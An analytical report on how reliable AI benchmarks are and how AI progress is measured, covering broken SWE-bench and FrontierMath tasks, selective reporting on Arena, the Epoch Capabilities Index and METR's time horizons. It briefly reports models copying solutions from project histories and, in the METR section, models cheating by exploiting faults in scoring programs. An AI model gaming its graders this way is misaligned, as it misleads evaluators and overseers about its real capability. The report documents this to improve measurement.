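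OpenAI competes on these tests, so an outside check is useful. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, audited the whole set and judged 15% to 24% of the tasks unsolvable, which would put the highest achievable score between 76% and 85%. The top score of 80.3% is above OpenAI's range but within this one. Part of that score may reflect copying rather than skill. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, Artificial Analysis, a firm that ranks models, had already dropped the test because some models copied solutions from the projects' recorded histories. Copying could affect sound tasks as well as broken ones, so the real improvement is hard to measure without new runs that prevent copying.

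### FrontierMath before and after correction

In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* carried a notice that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that the June update addressed errors in 42% of the whole set. Epoch AI corrected 135 problems and removed 12, which left 338.

Of the original 50 problems in FrontierMath's Tier 4, 12 were corrected and 7 removed, so 38% had errors. Such errors make progress look smaller than it is. Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026), an agency's blog post and not a strong source, reports that, as one would expect, scores rose across the board after the correction and the rankings stayed broadly the same.

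The correction also distorts the trend if someone compares the 31.3% on the old version with GPT-6 Astra's 97.6% on the new one. If all 19 faulty problems had been impossible to get right, the earlier model would have solved about half of the sound ones (31.3 ÷ 0.62), and the rise would be about 47 points instead of 66. This is the extreme case, since some errors may not have changed the marking, so correcting the test could account for up to 19 points of the apparent rise.

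FrontierMath's problems are nearly all private, which makes contamination less likely than on SWE-bench. But OpenAI funded the benchmark and has exclusive access to a subset of it. The arrangement is awkward now that an OpenAI model holds the record, though it doesn't show that the company trained on the problems.

The high error rates found in 2026 may reflect closer inspection rather than worse tests. OpenAI says models can now inspect tasks, tests and failed attempts at a depth that used to be impractical, and Epoch AI's review also relied on AI. Older benchmarks may contain just as many errors that nobody has looked for.

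### Picking the best score on the Arena

Arena relies on users' votes, so it has no answer key that could contain errors, and it receives new questions every day. But it has other weaknesses. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined two million votes on 243 models and found that some companies privately tested many unreleased versions before choosing one to publish. Meta tested 27 in the three months before its Llama 4 release, and Google tested 10 in the same period.

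A model's rating reflects both its true strength and some luck, because a limited number of people vote on it. A company that tests twenty versions and publishes only the highest rating therefore tends to pick a lucky one, even if all twenty are equally good. To show the effect of luck, the researchers submitted the same model twice under different names. The two entries scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them on the leaderboard.

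Arena replied that both scores had margins of error of around 20 points, so the difference was ordinary noise. This is correct, but a company exploits that noise when it chooses the higher score. Arena's argument about the size of the effect is stronger. Singh and colleagues had simulated large gains from private testing, though their figures are inconsistent, with about 100 points for 10 versions in their summary and about 50 points for 20 in their main text. Arena objected that these gains follow from a spread of scores that the researchers chose. It put the real effect at about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, and said that it fades as new users vote on the released model.

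Even an 11-point difference could change the order at the top, where nine points separated first and third place in March 2026. A difference of that size matters much less for the long trend, since the best rating on Stanford HAI's chart rose from 1,322 in early 2023 to 1,503 three years later. Selective reporting would make progress look faster only if companies gained more from it each year.

The software developer Simon Willison was disappointed by Arena's first public response, which stressed that it publishes only the score of the model a company releases. He argued that this misses the main problem, because a company can still release whichever version scores best and leave the other results unpublished. Arena later announced that if a company had tested more than ten versions at once, it would mark the score as provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in. According to its leaderboard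 policy, published under its earlier name, LMArena, it has also logged changes of method publicly since September 2025.

Singh and colleagues also object to unequal access to data. They estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all the votes and questions, while 83 models whose weights anyone can download together received 29.7% and 41 fully open-source models received another 8.9%. Arena countered that open models account for 40.9%, which is close to the sum of the researchers' two figures, so the dispute is mostly over which models count as open.

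Access to the data matters because companies can train on it. In one experiment, increasing the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70% raised its win rate on ArenaHard, a fixed test based on Arena questions, from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. Arena objected that ArenaHard has only 500 questions and uses an AI model as the judge, so the gain may not carry over to human votes. That is a fair objection to the size of the gain, but the experiment still supports the worry that a model can get better at the kind of question people ask on Arena without getting much better in general. When that happens, Arena scores overstate progress.

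Both sides have an interest in the outcome. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which submits models to Arena and started the study after it thought its models were getting too few votes. Arena was defending its own product. The Llama 4 case is better supported, because Arena itself confirmed part of it. In a statement that Willison (2025) reproduces, Arena wrote that Meta should have made clearer that its entry was a version customised to please human voters. Meta disputes the separate allegation that it trained on benchmark questions.

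### What developers disclose

Outsiders can check for contamination much more easily if they know what a model was trained on, and developers are telling them less. The average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which rates companies out of 100 on how much they disclose about their models, fell from 58 to 40. The average can also change because the list of companies or questions changes, so the 18-point drop is only a rough guide to how much disclosure has declined. Stanford HAI likewise finds that the most capable models are now among the least transparent.

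Developers also choose which results to disclose. In its chapter on responsible AI, Stanford HAI notes that almost all leading developers publish results on capability tests such as MMLU and SWE-bench, while few publish results on safety or fairness tests. A company that can choose which tests, settings and versions to report will tend to choose flattering ones, which overstates the level of capability. Less disclosure also makes the other faults harder to detect and correct, so the same published score deserves less confidence than it did when developers revealed more. Less disclosure does not by itself push the trend up or down.

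### The useful life of a test

The AI Index says in the highlights of its technical chapter that benchmarks last months, but its main text says they often last a few years. The coding tests' lifespans were closer to the first figure. OpenAI published SWE-bench Verified in August 2024 and dropped it 18 months later, and it endorsed SWE-bench Pro for only five months. Faulty tasks shorten a test's life because models reach the highest achievable score long before 100%.

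Frequent replacement of tests can make steady progress look uneven. Designers want a new test to be hard, so they choose tasks that current models mostly fail. The first scores are therefore low, which leaves room for a steep climb. Scores on the old test level off at about the same time because few unsolved tasks remain. A reader who moves from the old chart to the new one sees a slowdown followed by a surge.

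Private tests are one remedy, because developers cannot easily train on questions they have never seen. OpenAI recommends them and points to its own GDPval, for which professionals write the tasks in private and trained reviewers grade the results. Such tests are expensive, and the public has to trust their owners. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) examines the risks of evaluators hiding part of their process. FrontierMath illustrates one of these risks, since outsiders could not inspect most of the problems in which Epoch AI eventually found errors. Questions also become less private with use, because an evaluator testing a model that runs on its developer's computers has to send the questions there. Singh and colleagues describe how companies collect Arena's questions in this way.

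Regularly refreshed questions are the other main remedy. Stanford HAI cites a 2025 proposal by Cheng and colleagues for supervised exams with new questions and delayed publication of results. New questions limit contamination, but they may be easier or harder than the old ones, so a higher score next year may not mean a better model. Running older models on the new questions too solves this, but only while those models remain available. On Arena, Singh and colleagues found that 205 of the 243 public models had entirely or almost entirely stopped appearing in votes, so few people were still comparing them with their successors.

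## Many results combined into one score

Tracking AI progress over several years requires a scale that stays usable when individual tests are replaced. Two such scales are the Arena rating, which combines users' votes between pairs of models, and the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines scores from many benchmarks. Both give each model a single number, and only the differences between these numbers are meaningful.

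### What a lead on the Arena means

Arena's ratings work like those of chess players. A formula turns the difference between two ratings into an expected win rate:

expected win rate of A against B = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((B's rating − A's rating) ÷ 400))

A model's expected win rate is 50% against a model with an equal rating, 64% with a lead of 100 points, and 91% with a lead of 400 points. Arena chooses the ratings that make these expected win rates match the recorded votes as closely as possible. The scale has no maximum, so it can't saturate as a fixed test does, but the gaps between models can still shrink if users no longer notice which answer is better.

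In March 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 led with a rating of 1,503, and the best Chinese model, ByteDance's Dola-Seed-2.0-Preview, had 1,464. According to The Next Web (2026), the AI Index describes this lead as a gap of 2.7%. That percentage is the 39-point lead divided by 1,464, and it means very little because the ratings have no true zero. If Arena added 1,000 points to every rating, the expected win rates would stay the same, but the gap would shrink to 1.6%. If it subtracted 1,000 points, the gap would grow to 8.4%. The expected win rate describes the lead better. For a 39-point lead, the formula predicts that users will prefer the American model about 56% of the time.

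The Next Web writes that the gap "has collapsed to 2.7%" from between 17.5 and 31.6 percentage points on major benchmarks in May 2023. The older figures are differences between shares of correct answers, while the 2.7% is a percentage of a rating, so they can't be compared. The gap may well have narrowed a great deal, but we can't tell by how much from these numbers.

The AI Index treats open-weight models, which anyone can download, in the same way. Stanford HAI reports that the best closed model led the best open one by 3.3% in March 2026, up from 0.5% in August 2024. At the ratings of the time, the lead grew from about 7 points to about 48, which raised the closed model's expected win rate from 51% to 57%. The gap reopened, but users would still prefer the open model's answer more than four times in ten.

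Even three years of progress look modest in these terms. The best rating rose by 181 points between early 2023 and March 2026, so the top model of March 2026 should win about 74% of votes against the top model of early 2023. Many of the questions people ask are probably easy enough for both models to answer well.

### How the ECI joins different tests

The ECI grew out of a method that Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) describe in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. Google DeepMind funded the work and employs two of its five authors; the other three work at Epoch AI. The team collected 1,324 scores from 179 AI models on 38 benchmarks. Most models had scores on only a few benchmarks, so the data cover about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs.

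The method gives each model a capability, and each benchmark a difficulty and a slope. An S-shaped logistic curve connects them:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope determines how quickly the score changes around that point. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks that have the same difficulty, 145.4, but different slopes:

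| Model's ECI | Expected score on WeirdML (slope 0.08) | Expected score on ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |

Raising a score from 20% to 80% takes about 35 ECI points on WeirdML but only about 13 on ARC-AGI. ARC-AGI therefore separates models of similar capability well, but it saturates sooner.

Models that took several tests link the old benchmarks to the new ones. Suppose an easy test and a hard test both have a slope of 0.1. An old model took only the easy test and scored 50%, so its capability equals that test's difficulty. A newer model scored 88% on the easy test, which puts it 20 points above the old model. It scored 12% on the hard test, which puts it 20 points below that test's difficulty. The latest model took only the hard test and scored 50%, so it is 40 points above the old model, although the two never took the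 same test.

For example, Epoch AI lists GPT-5 mini at medium effort with an ECI of about 142, a score of 78% on a mock version of an American mathematics competition, and 19% on FrontierMath. These results help to compare models that are too weak for FrontierMath with models that are too strong for the competition questions.

A link that depends on one model is unreliable. If the newer model's training data in the invented example had included answers to the hard test, that test would look too easy and the latest model too weak. Epoch AI therefore needs many overlapping results. It includes a model only if at least four of its scores fall between 10% and 90%, because scores near 0% or 100% give little information about capability.

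The scale's starting point and unit are arbitrary. For example, adding the same number to every capability and difficulty leaves all the expected scores unchanged. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. A model with an ECI of 165 is therefore not 10% better than GPT-5, just as an Arena rating of 1,503 is not 2.7% better than one of 1,464. A more useful yardstick is the jump of about 24 points from GPT-4 to GPT-5, which many people have used.

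Epoch AI has since changed how it estimates the scores. Barry (2026) explains in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* that the new method gives better-justified estimates of uncertainty. Each model now has a range of plausible values, and its ECI is their average. The 90% intervals for the leading models of 2026 extend roughly three points either side of the score, so a lead of one or two points is weak evidence that a model is better.

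### The US-China gap on the ECI

Stanford HAI's *Technical Performance* states that the gap between American and Chinese models has "effectively closed". This is a fair description of a 56% win rate on the Arena, but the ECI shows a larger gap. In early March 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro had an ECI of 158.6, while the highest Chinese score Epoch AI lists for that date was 148.2, for Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. The two models' 90% intervals are far apart. American models had passed the Chinese score in August 2025, with GPT-5, so China was about seven months behind.

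ByteDance's model, the highest-rated Chinese model on the Arena, is not in Epoch AI's table, and including it might narrow the gap. The two scales also measure different things. Arena ratings reflect users' preferences, while many of the ECI's benchmarks consist of hard problems in mathematics and reasoning. Users can like a model nearly as much as the leader even if it solves far fewer of those problems.

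Stating the gap in months avoids the trouble with percentages, since it doesn't depend on where the scale starts. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* of 16 October 2026 puts open-weight models six to seven months behind closed ones in cybersecurity, based on a separate index, the Cyber ECI.

### What a single number leaves out

Models from different companies have different strengths, which one number can't capture. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better on SWE-bench Verified than their overall capability predicted, and several did worse on GeoBench, a test that involves images. Gemini models tended to show the opposite pattern. In an earlier analysis of nearly the same data, Greg Burnham found that two numbers explain most of the differences between scores. One is close to general capability, and he called the other "Claudiness", a combination of strong coding with weak vision and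 mathematics.

The single number still predicts most results fairly well. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, it explained 81% of the variation on average. It would work less well if the scale also included people, because most people find abstract puzzles easy and graduate science questions nearly impossible, and the reverse is true of many models.

The score also depends on which benchmarks are included. Splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would make it count twice, even though the questions and answers were the same. Ho and colleagues also say their collection probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning. An ECI that gave more weight to long office tasks or household robots could show a different pace of progress.

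Broken tasks can also distort the scale. Because the logistic curve rises to 100%, the method wrongly counts points lost to broken tasks as a lack of capability. Hardly any model has done well on new, very hard benchmarks, so there is little evidence of how difficult they are, and Ho and colleagues think their method overestimates that difficulty.

### Testing for a change of pace

To test whether progress had accelerated, Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* compared a single straight line, which represents steady progress, with two lines that join at a break. The analysis covered 149 models from December 2021 to December 2025 but fitted the lines only to the scores of the 17 that had set a new record. The researchers tried 5,000 possible dates for the break and chose the one that gave the smallest errors, 8 April 2024. The best score rose by 8.3 points a year before that date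 and by 15.5 points a year after it, an increase in the rate of about 85%, which the headline rounds up to 90%.

Two joined lines always fit at least as well as one, because they can bend. Epoch AI allowed for this with two standard criteria, AIC and BIC, which penalise a formula for each extra quantity that has to be estimated. The version with a break scored better on both. According to AIC, the evidence for the break was 13.5 times as strong as the evidence for a single line. That ratio overstates the evidence, because it leaves out a correction that statisticians usually make when there are so few points. With the correction, the ratio falls to about 4.

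Epoch AI also repeated the analysis on randomly resampled data. A trend with a break scored better than one without in about 90% of the samples on AIC and about 80% on BIC. The speed-up ranged from 1.3 to 3.1 times, and the date of the break from March 2023 to August 2024. The pace therefore probably rose within this period, but "almost twice as fast" is only the middle of a wide range.

Ho and colleagues had found a break in the same month and a speed-up of 1.95 times. Converted to ECI points, their rates are about 8.4 a year before the break and 16.4 after it. Because both analyses use much of the same data and the same basic formula, their agreement supports the calculations but doesn't independently confirm the speed-up. Ho and colleagues also tried their detection method on artificial data in which progress never sped up. On average, they still detected an acceleration in 38% of cases,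 so they recommend the method for flagging possible accelerations, not for proving them.

### The slow year after GPT-4

The rate before the break averages two very different periods. In Epoch AI's table, the record score rose from 104.0 for DeepMind's Gopher in December 2021 to 125.8 for GPT-4 in March 2023, or about 17 points a year. Nearly a year later, Claude 3 Opus raised it by less than one point. By these scores, progress since 2024 has been about as fast as before GPT-4, with an unusually slow year in between.

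The early scores are too uncertain to settle this. Gopher's 90% interval is 82 to 110 and GPT-4's is 115 to 133, so the true pace in 2022 could have been much lower or higher. Epoch AI advises caution with scores from before 2023 and reports that leaving them out doesn't change its conclusions much. But without those scores, the slow year makes up most of the comparison period, and almost any normal pace would look like an acceleration.

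Epoch AI links the break to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. The first of these, OpenAI's o1-mini and o1-preview, came out in September 2024, five months after the estimated break. The method may explain this gap, because it fits two lines that have to meet and so cannot show a sudden jump. In Epoch AI's later table, o1-mini scored 136.6, up from the previous record of 130.0. The best fit accounts for such a jump by starting the steeper line earlier.

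### One step up or a rate that keeps rising

A single step up in the rate of progress in 2024 and a rate that rises every year are both accelerations, but they lead to very different forecasts. If the rate stepped up once, progress has been steady since then, whereas a rate that keeps rising will bring more progress each year than the last. The analysis with joined lines can't show which occurred, because it didn't include a curve that steepens smoothly. Epoch AI acknowledges in its introduction to the method that real accelerations may be more continuous than a single break.

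Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* compared more kinds of curve, including a hyperbolic one, which grows ever steeper. It judged each curve by how well it predicted data not used to fit it. This is a better test because a flexible curve can fit past scores well and still predict badly. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of a speed-up since 2023: the ECI, METR's time horizon on a logarithmic scale, and an index of mathematics tests. Across these three, two separate straight lines predicted best, which favours a single step up in pace.

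Later scores mostly support the same conclusion. Epoch AI reports that the record has risen "linearly by 14 points per year" since September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. The record rose 14.8 points a year from o1-mini to GPT-5, and 14.9 points a year from GPT-5 to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. If the rate had been rising steadily, the second figure should have been clearly higher.

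The best-known models can give the opposite impression. The table uses Epoch AI's scores. The score for GPT-6 Astra comes from Epoch AI's September 2026 page on that model.

| Model | Release | ECI | Average gain per year since the model above |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | – |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 9.3 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 (fixed) | 11.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 167 | 15.8 |

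A chart of every record score is a better guide to the pace of progress than a table of a few well-known models. The apparent rise in the rate at every step in the last column depends partly on which models are listed. The first gain includes the slow year after GPT-4, and the gain after o1 looks small because o1 was about two points above the trend when it came out.

GPT-6 Astra is also slightly above the trend. A straight line through the 13 records from o1-mini to Claude Fable 5 reaches about 165 in early September 2026, two points below Astra's score. That gap is within the usual uncertainty for a single model. Several more releases above the line would be better evidence of a new acceleration.

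There may already be signs of faster progress inside Anthropic. According to the website Globaia, METR estimated in an assessment published on 5 November 2026 that progress at the company had about doubled. METR's estimate of the benchmark trend was higher than Anthropic's own, mainly because it included newer, unreleased models. If the estimate is right, public scores should start to rise faster as such models come out.

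Outsiders can't currently check this trend, which comes from Anthropic's own version of the ECI. An online profile titled *Epoch AI* explains that most benchmarks in that version are internal and its scores are not directly comparable with the public ones. According to Globaia's summary, METR concluded that the public has to rely on its judgement much more than would be ideal.

### Why the scale matters

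Steady progress on the ECI can look like a surge or a slowdown on a single benchmark. If the best model gained 10 ECI points every year, starting at 125, its expected scores on ARC-AGI would be about 1%, 10%, 48%, 88% and 98%. The yearly gains would be 9, 38, 40 and 10 percentage points, so someone who followed only this test would see progress speed up and then slow down, even though the ECI rose at a constant rate. The large one-year gains that the AI Index reports on its newer tests could come from the same middle range, where scores rise fastest.

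*General capability*, a forum post, argues that AI capability has no good vertical axis, and compares the ECI to IQ. Going from an IQ of 85 to 100 is not necessarily the same increase in intelligence as going from 115 to 130, and the size of an ECI point likewise depends on the assumptions behind the formula. This is a sound objection to claims about how much "more intelligent" models become each year. It applies less to comparisons of rank or of months behind the leader, which don't require every point to be worth the same.

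Time gives the units a more concrete meaning. METR's time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. Ho and colleagues compared their capability scores with METR's measurements and found a close relationship:

time horizon in minutes = e^(3.69 × capability − 4.58)

Capability here is in the researchers' original units, in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 1.81 and GPT-5 scores 2.65. A capability of 2.0 corresponds to tasks of about 16 minutes, 2.5 to about 1 hour 44 minutes, and 3.0 to about 11 hours. Each half-point increase multiplies the time horizon by about six, so the first adds about an hour and a half and the second adds more than nine hours.

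These time horizons form a straight line on a logarithmic axis, where equal distances stand for equal multiples, and a steepening curve on an ordinary axis. Someone who measures AI progress in hours can therefore say it has been accelerating all along, even though the pace measured in ECI points has been steady since late 2024.

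## The length of tasks AI can complete

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced METR's time horizon because benchmarks saturate too quickly to compare models as far apart as GPT-2 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on one scale.

A model's time horizon is measured in the time a skilled person needs for a task, not the time the model can work unattended. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the web page where the group tracks its results, models usually finish the tasks they succeed at several times faster than people do. A thousand separate one-hour problems don't make a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could solve them all in an hour.

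### From timed tasks to a time horizon

The first version used 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take seconds, such as picking out the shell script from a list of files. Fixing a fault in the input files of a molecular simulation takes about nine minutes, writing a script that converts data from one format to another takes 56 minutes, and speeding up a program for testing trading strategies by a factor of 30 takes eight hours. A program scores every result.

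METR hired professionals with about five years' experience on average to do the tasks as quickly as they could. They made over 800 attempts, totaling 2,529 hours. A task's rating is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts, an average that gives less weight to a few very slow ones. METR had no such times for 21 tasks, so its researchers estimated them. On the two sets that contain the longer tasks, only 286 of 558 attempts succeeded. The people who failed might have needed longer than those who succeeded, in which case the ratings understate how long the hard tasks take.

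Each model then attempted each task about eight times. Every attempt counts as a success or a failure, and on tasks with a graded score the model has to reach a level that represents human performance. Finally, the researchers fitted an S-shaped curve to each model's results:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−slope × (ln(time horizon) − ln(task's human time))))

A model has a 50% chance of completing a task that takes humans as long as the model's time horizon. The curve relating the chance of success to human working time has the same form as the one behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, but a task's difficulty is based on that working time instead of on the models' scores.

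The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *The latest AI scaling graph*, called it a flawed premise to rate a problem's difficulty for AI by how long it takes a person. He has a point about any single task, since tasks that take people the same time vary widely in how difficult they are for models. Over the whole suite, however, human time accounts for about four-fifths of the variation in success rates. That is good enough for measuring a trend, but it doesn't help much in predicting whether a model can do a particular two-hour job.

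### The flat curve of Claude Opus 4.5

METR first measured Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025 and found a 50% time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, a record at the time. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that the model's 80% time horizon was only 27 minutes, about the same as for older models.

These two values determine the whole curve. At 80% there are four successes for every failure, so the slope multiplied by the difference between the logarithms must equal ln 4, or 1.386:

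slope = 1.386 ÷ ln(289 minutes ÷ 27 minutes) = 0.585

Kwa and colleagues found that 50% horizons were usually four to six times as long as 80% horizons. For Opus 4.5, the ratio was almost eleven. The table compares Opus 4.5's curve with one that has the same 50% point and a ratio of five.

| Human time for the task | Predicted success, Opus 4.5 | Predicted success, ratio of five |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 91% | 97% |
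| 1 hour | 71% | 79% |
| 4 h 49 min | 50% | 50% |
| 8 hours | 43% | 39% |
| 24 hours | 28% | 20% |

The flatter curve means that a task's length has less influence on whether the model succeeds. Opus 4.5 failed more short tasks and solved more very long ones than its 50% horizon would suggest. Part of the flatness may be noise, because the suite then had only 14 tasks of eight hours or more. METR thought the upper end of the confidence interval, over 20 hours, was probably noise.

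A model's chance of success can vary widely between tasks near its 50% horizon. GPT-5's horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes on the original suite. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third and had mixed results on the rest. A user who can learn which tasks the model reliably completes can get a success rate above 50% by giving it those tasks.

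A 50% success rate is still a low bar, as Marcus stresses in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, and he asks for results at 95% or 99%. METR replies that measuring at these rates would require many more tasks, and very short ones, and that a few broken tasks could distort the result. For example, extending the curve for Opus 4.5 to 99% gives a horizon of about seven seconds, but this figure depends almost entirely on the assumed shape of the curve. The 80% horizon is a reasonable compromise. In the 2025 data it doubled every 204 days, compared with 207 days for the 50% horizon, so the choice of success rate hardly affected how fast the horizon grew, though it greatly changed its length.

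### Time horizons from GPT-4 to Claude Mythos Preview

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), released in January, expanded the suite to 228 tasks and increased the number of long ones from 14 to 31. On 3 March, METR corrected a mistake in its regularisation, which keeps the fitted curves from taking extreme shapes. The correction lowered recent models' time horizon estimates by up to 20%, or about a month of progress at METR's fastest doubling time.

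The earlier values in the table come from METR's January release. The values for o1 and GPT-5.2 come from Lee's *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026), and the value for Claude Opus 4.6 comes from Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026).

| Model | Release | 50% time horizon | 95% interval | March 2026 correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 min | 1.6–6.9 min | before |
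| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 5 min | 3–10 min | before |
| o1 | December 2024 | about 40 min | – | after |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 h | 32 min–1 h 46 min | before |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 h 1 min | 1 h 14 min–3 h 21 min | before |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 h 34 min | 1 h 57 min–8 h | before |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 h 20 min | 2 h 50 min–12 h 9 min | before |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | about 6 h | – | after |
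| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 h | 5.3–66 h | after |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 2026 | at least 16 h | beyond the reliable range | after |

The trend is more certain than any single value, despite the wide intervals. If the suite happens to contain tasks that suit AI models, all the horizons will be too high together, but their growth rate will still be about right.

Transcripts of failed attempts give some idea of what improved. Kwa and colleagues sorted 31 failures of a late-2023 version of GPT-4 and 32 of o1 by type. In 12 of its failures, GPT-4 repeated an action that did not work, compared with 2 for o1. But o1 gave up too early in 16 cases, compared with 8 for GPT-4. The comparison isn't quite even, because o1 solved more tasks, so its failures were on harder ones.

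### Why the doubling time depends on the start date

METR calculates the doubling time by drawing a straight line through the logarithms of the time horizons. The answer depends on which models the line includes:

| Models released since | Doubling time, original suite | Doubling time, revised suite | Growth per year, revised suite |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 7 times |
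| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17 times |

The doubling time depends on the start date because progress was uneven. On the original suite, the horizon doubled about every seven months, from two seconds for GPT-2 in February 2019 to 5.4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023. Growth then almost stopped. GPT-4o came out fourteen months after GPT-4 and had a horizon only a minute and a half longer on the revised suite. Over the next year and a half, the horizon doubled about every three months, growing 64-fold to 5 hours 20 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5.

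A trend line that starts in 2019 averages all three periods, one that starts in 2023 combines the stall with the surge, and one that starts in 2024 covers mostly the surge. The stall is the slow year after GPT-4 that also appears in the Epoch Capabilities Index.

The choice of tasks also affects the estimates. The revised suite shortened the estimated doubling time for models since 2023 by a fifth, although most of the tasks were the same. The estimated task length fell by 35% for one version of GPT-4 and 57% for another, but rose by 55% for GPT-5, which made the trend line steeper. METR thinks the added tasks come from a slightly different range of difficulty.

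Progress has accelerated on a logarithmic scale only if the doubling time has become shorter, and it has, from about seven months to three or four. But the shorter estimate is based on few models, and METR gives no confidence interval for the period since 2024. For the period since 2023, the confidence interval is 107 to 161 days, clearly below 196 days.

It is unclear whether the doubling time is still shrinking. METR defends its straight line by noting that an exponential curve fits the data much better than a hyperbolic one, whose doubling times keep getting shorter. But that comparison only covers data up to March 2025, before most of the fast growth.

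Later estimates of the doubling time are near four months. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) wrongly attributes this figure to the original plot, which showed seven months. Doubling every four months means an eightfold increase each year, less than half the increase implied by a doubling time of 89 days. Anyone who quotes a doubling time should therefore also give the period it covers and the success rate.

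### Too few long tasks

The suite can measure a model's horizon accurately only if it includes tasks the model fails. Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks, so METR could not set a firm upper limit on its horizon. Lee quotes David Rein of METR, who wrote, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." When METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it also noted on the chart that values above 16 hours are unreliable.

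Marcus replies that the suite can still measure much longer horizons if the threshold is 80% success. That threshold works well for tracking the trend, since Mythos Preview's 80% horizon is about four hours, well within the suite's range.

The human completion times are least reliable for the longest tasks, which now matter most. METR has timed people on only five of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and relies on estimates for the rest. An error of the same proportion on every task would not change the doubling time, but a proportionally larger error on long tasks would.

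When Kwa and colleagues repeated their analysis on SWE-bench Verified, they found a doubling time of around 70 days, compared with 143 days for 2024 models on METR's own tasks. This is probably because the people who estimated the SWE-bench times had in mind programmers who know the software well, and so underestimated the times for the easier tasks.

The trend would hold even with a fairly large error of this kind. From GPT-4o to Opus 4.6, the horizon rose from 5 minutes to about 12 hours in 21 months, doubling every 88 days. If the estimates for long tasks were double the true values, the horizon of Opus 4.6 would be 6 hours and the doubling time 103 days. Even the ends of the confidence interval for Opus 4.6, 5.3 and 66 hours, give doubling times of 106 and 66 days.

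Short-term changes are much less certain. Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5, and its estimated horizon was more than twice as long, but the interval around that estimate ranges from hardly any gain to more than three doublings. Lee therefore concludes that the apparent acceleration of early 2026 could be a statistical artefact.

Another problem is that some models cheat by exploiting a fault in the scoring program instead of doing the task. METR uses automated searches to find suspicious runs and has several people review them. In June 2026, its estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was 11 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored the cheating. The highest value is almost 25 times the lowest, a difference equal to about a year and a half of progress at four months per doubling, so the estimate is of almost no use for measuring the trend.

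METR has also proposed a measure called the "expenditure horizon", which does not depend on passing or failing tasks of a known length. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes it as the budget at which a person and an AI agent achieve the same improvement. The agent is cheaper below that budget, and the person is cheaper above it.

METR tried this on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. It estimated that human contestants need about 16 hours of work, or $2,500, for each 1% speed-up. Six AI models started from a record that people had already improved many times, and their expenditure horizons ranged from zero to $3,300. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress, while the newer GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 sped up training by about 1% and 1.5%. The human costs are very uncertain, and one contest can't establish a trend, but tasks measured this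 way don't become too easy to be informative.

### Newcomers' hours and experts' hours

The people METR timed were skilled but had never seen the projects, so a "two-hour task" is one that takes a new employee or a freelancer two hours. In a small test on METR's own software, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the regular maintainers to fix the same faults. The AI models succeeded as often as the contractors' times predicted, but less often than the maintainers' times predicted. By those ratios, a two-hour horizon corresponds to 7 to 24 minutes of work for someone who knows the project.

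Nathan Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that the tasks are unrealistic and the human sample is small and biased. METR had already acknowledged most of the first criticism. Its tasks rarely punish mistakes, rarely require using a limited resource sparingly, and never involve working with others. METR also rated its longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as novelty or a changing environment. Models did worse on messier tasks than on cleaner ones of the same length, but their success rose about as fast on both. This supports the trend within METR's task suite, though even the messier tasks there have automatic scoring.

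The complaint about the sample mainly affects the estimated length of tasks AI can complete. The doubling time would change only if these workers were unusually slow on long tasks in particular, and there are too few measured times for long tasks to rule that out.

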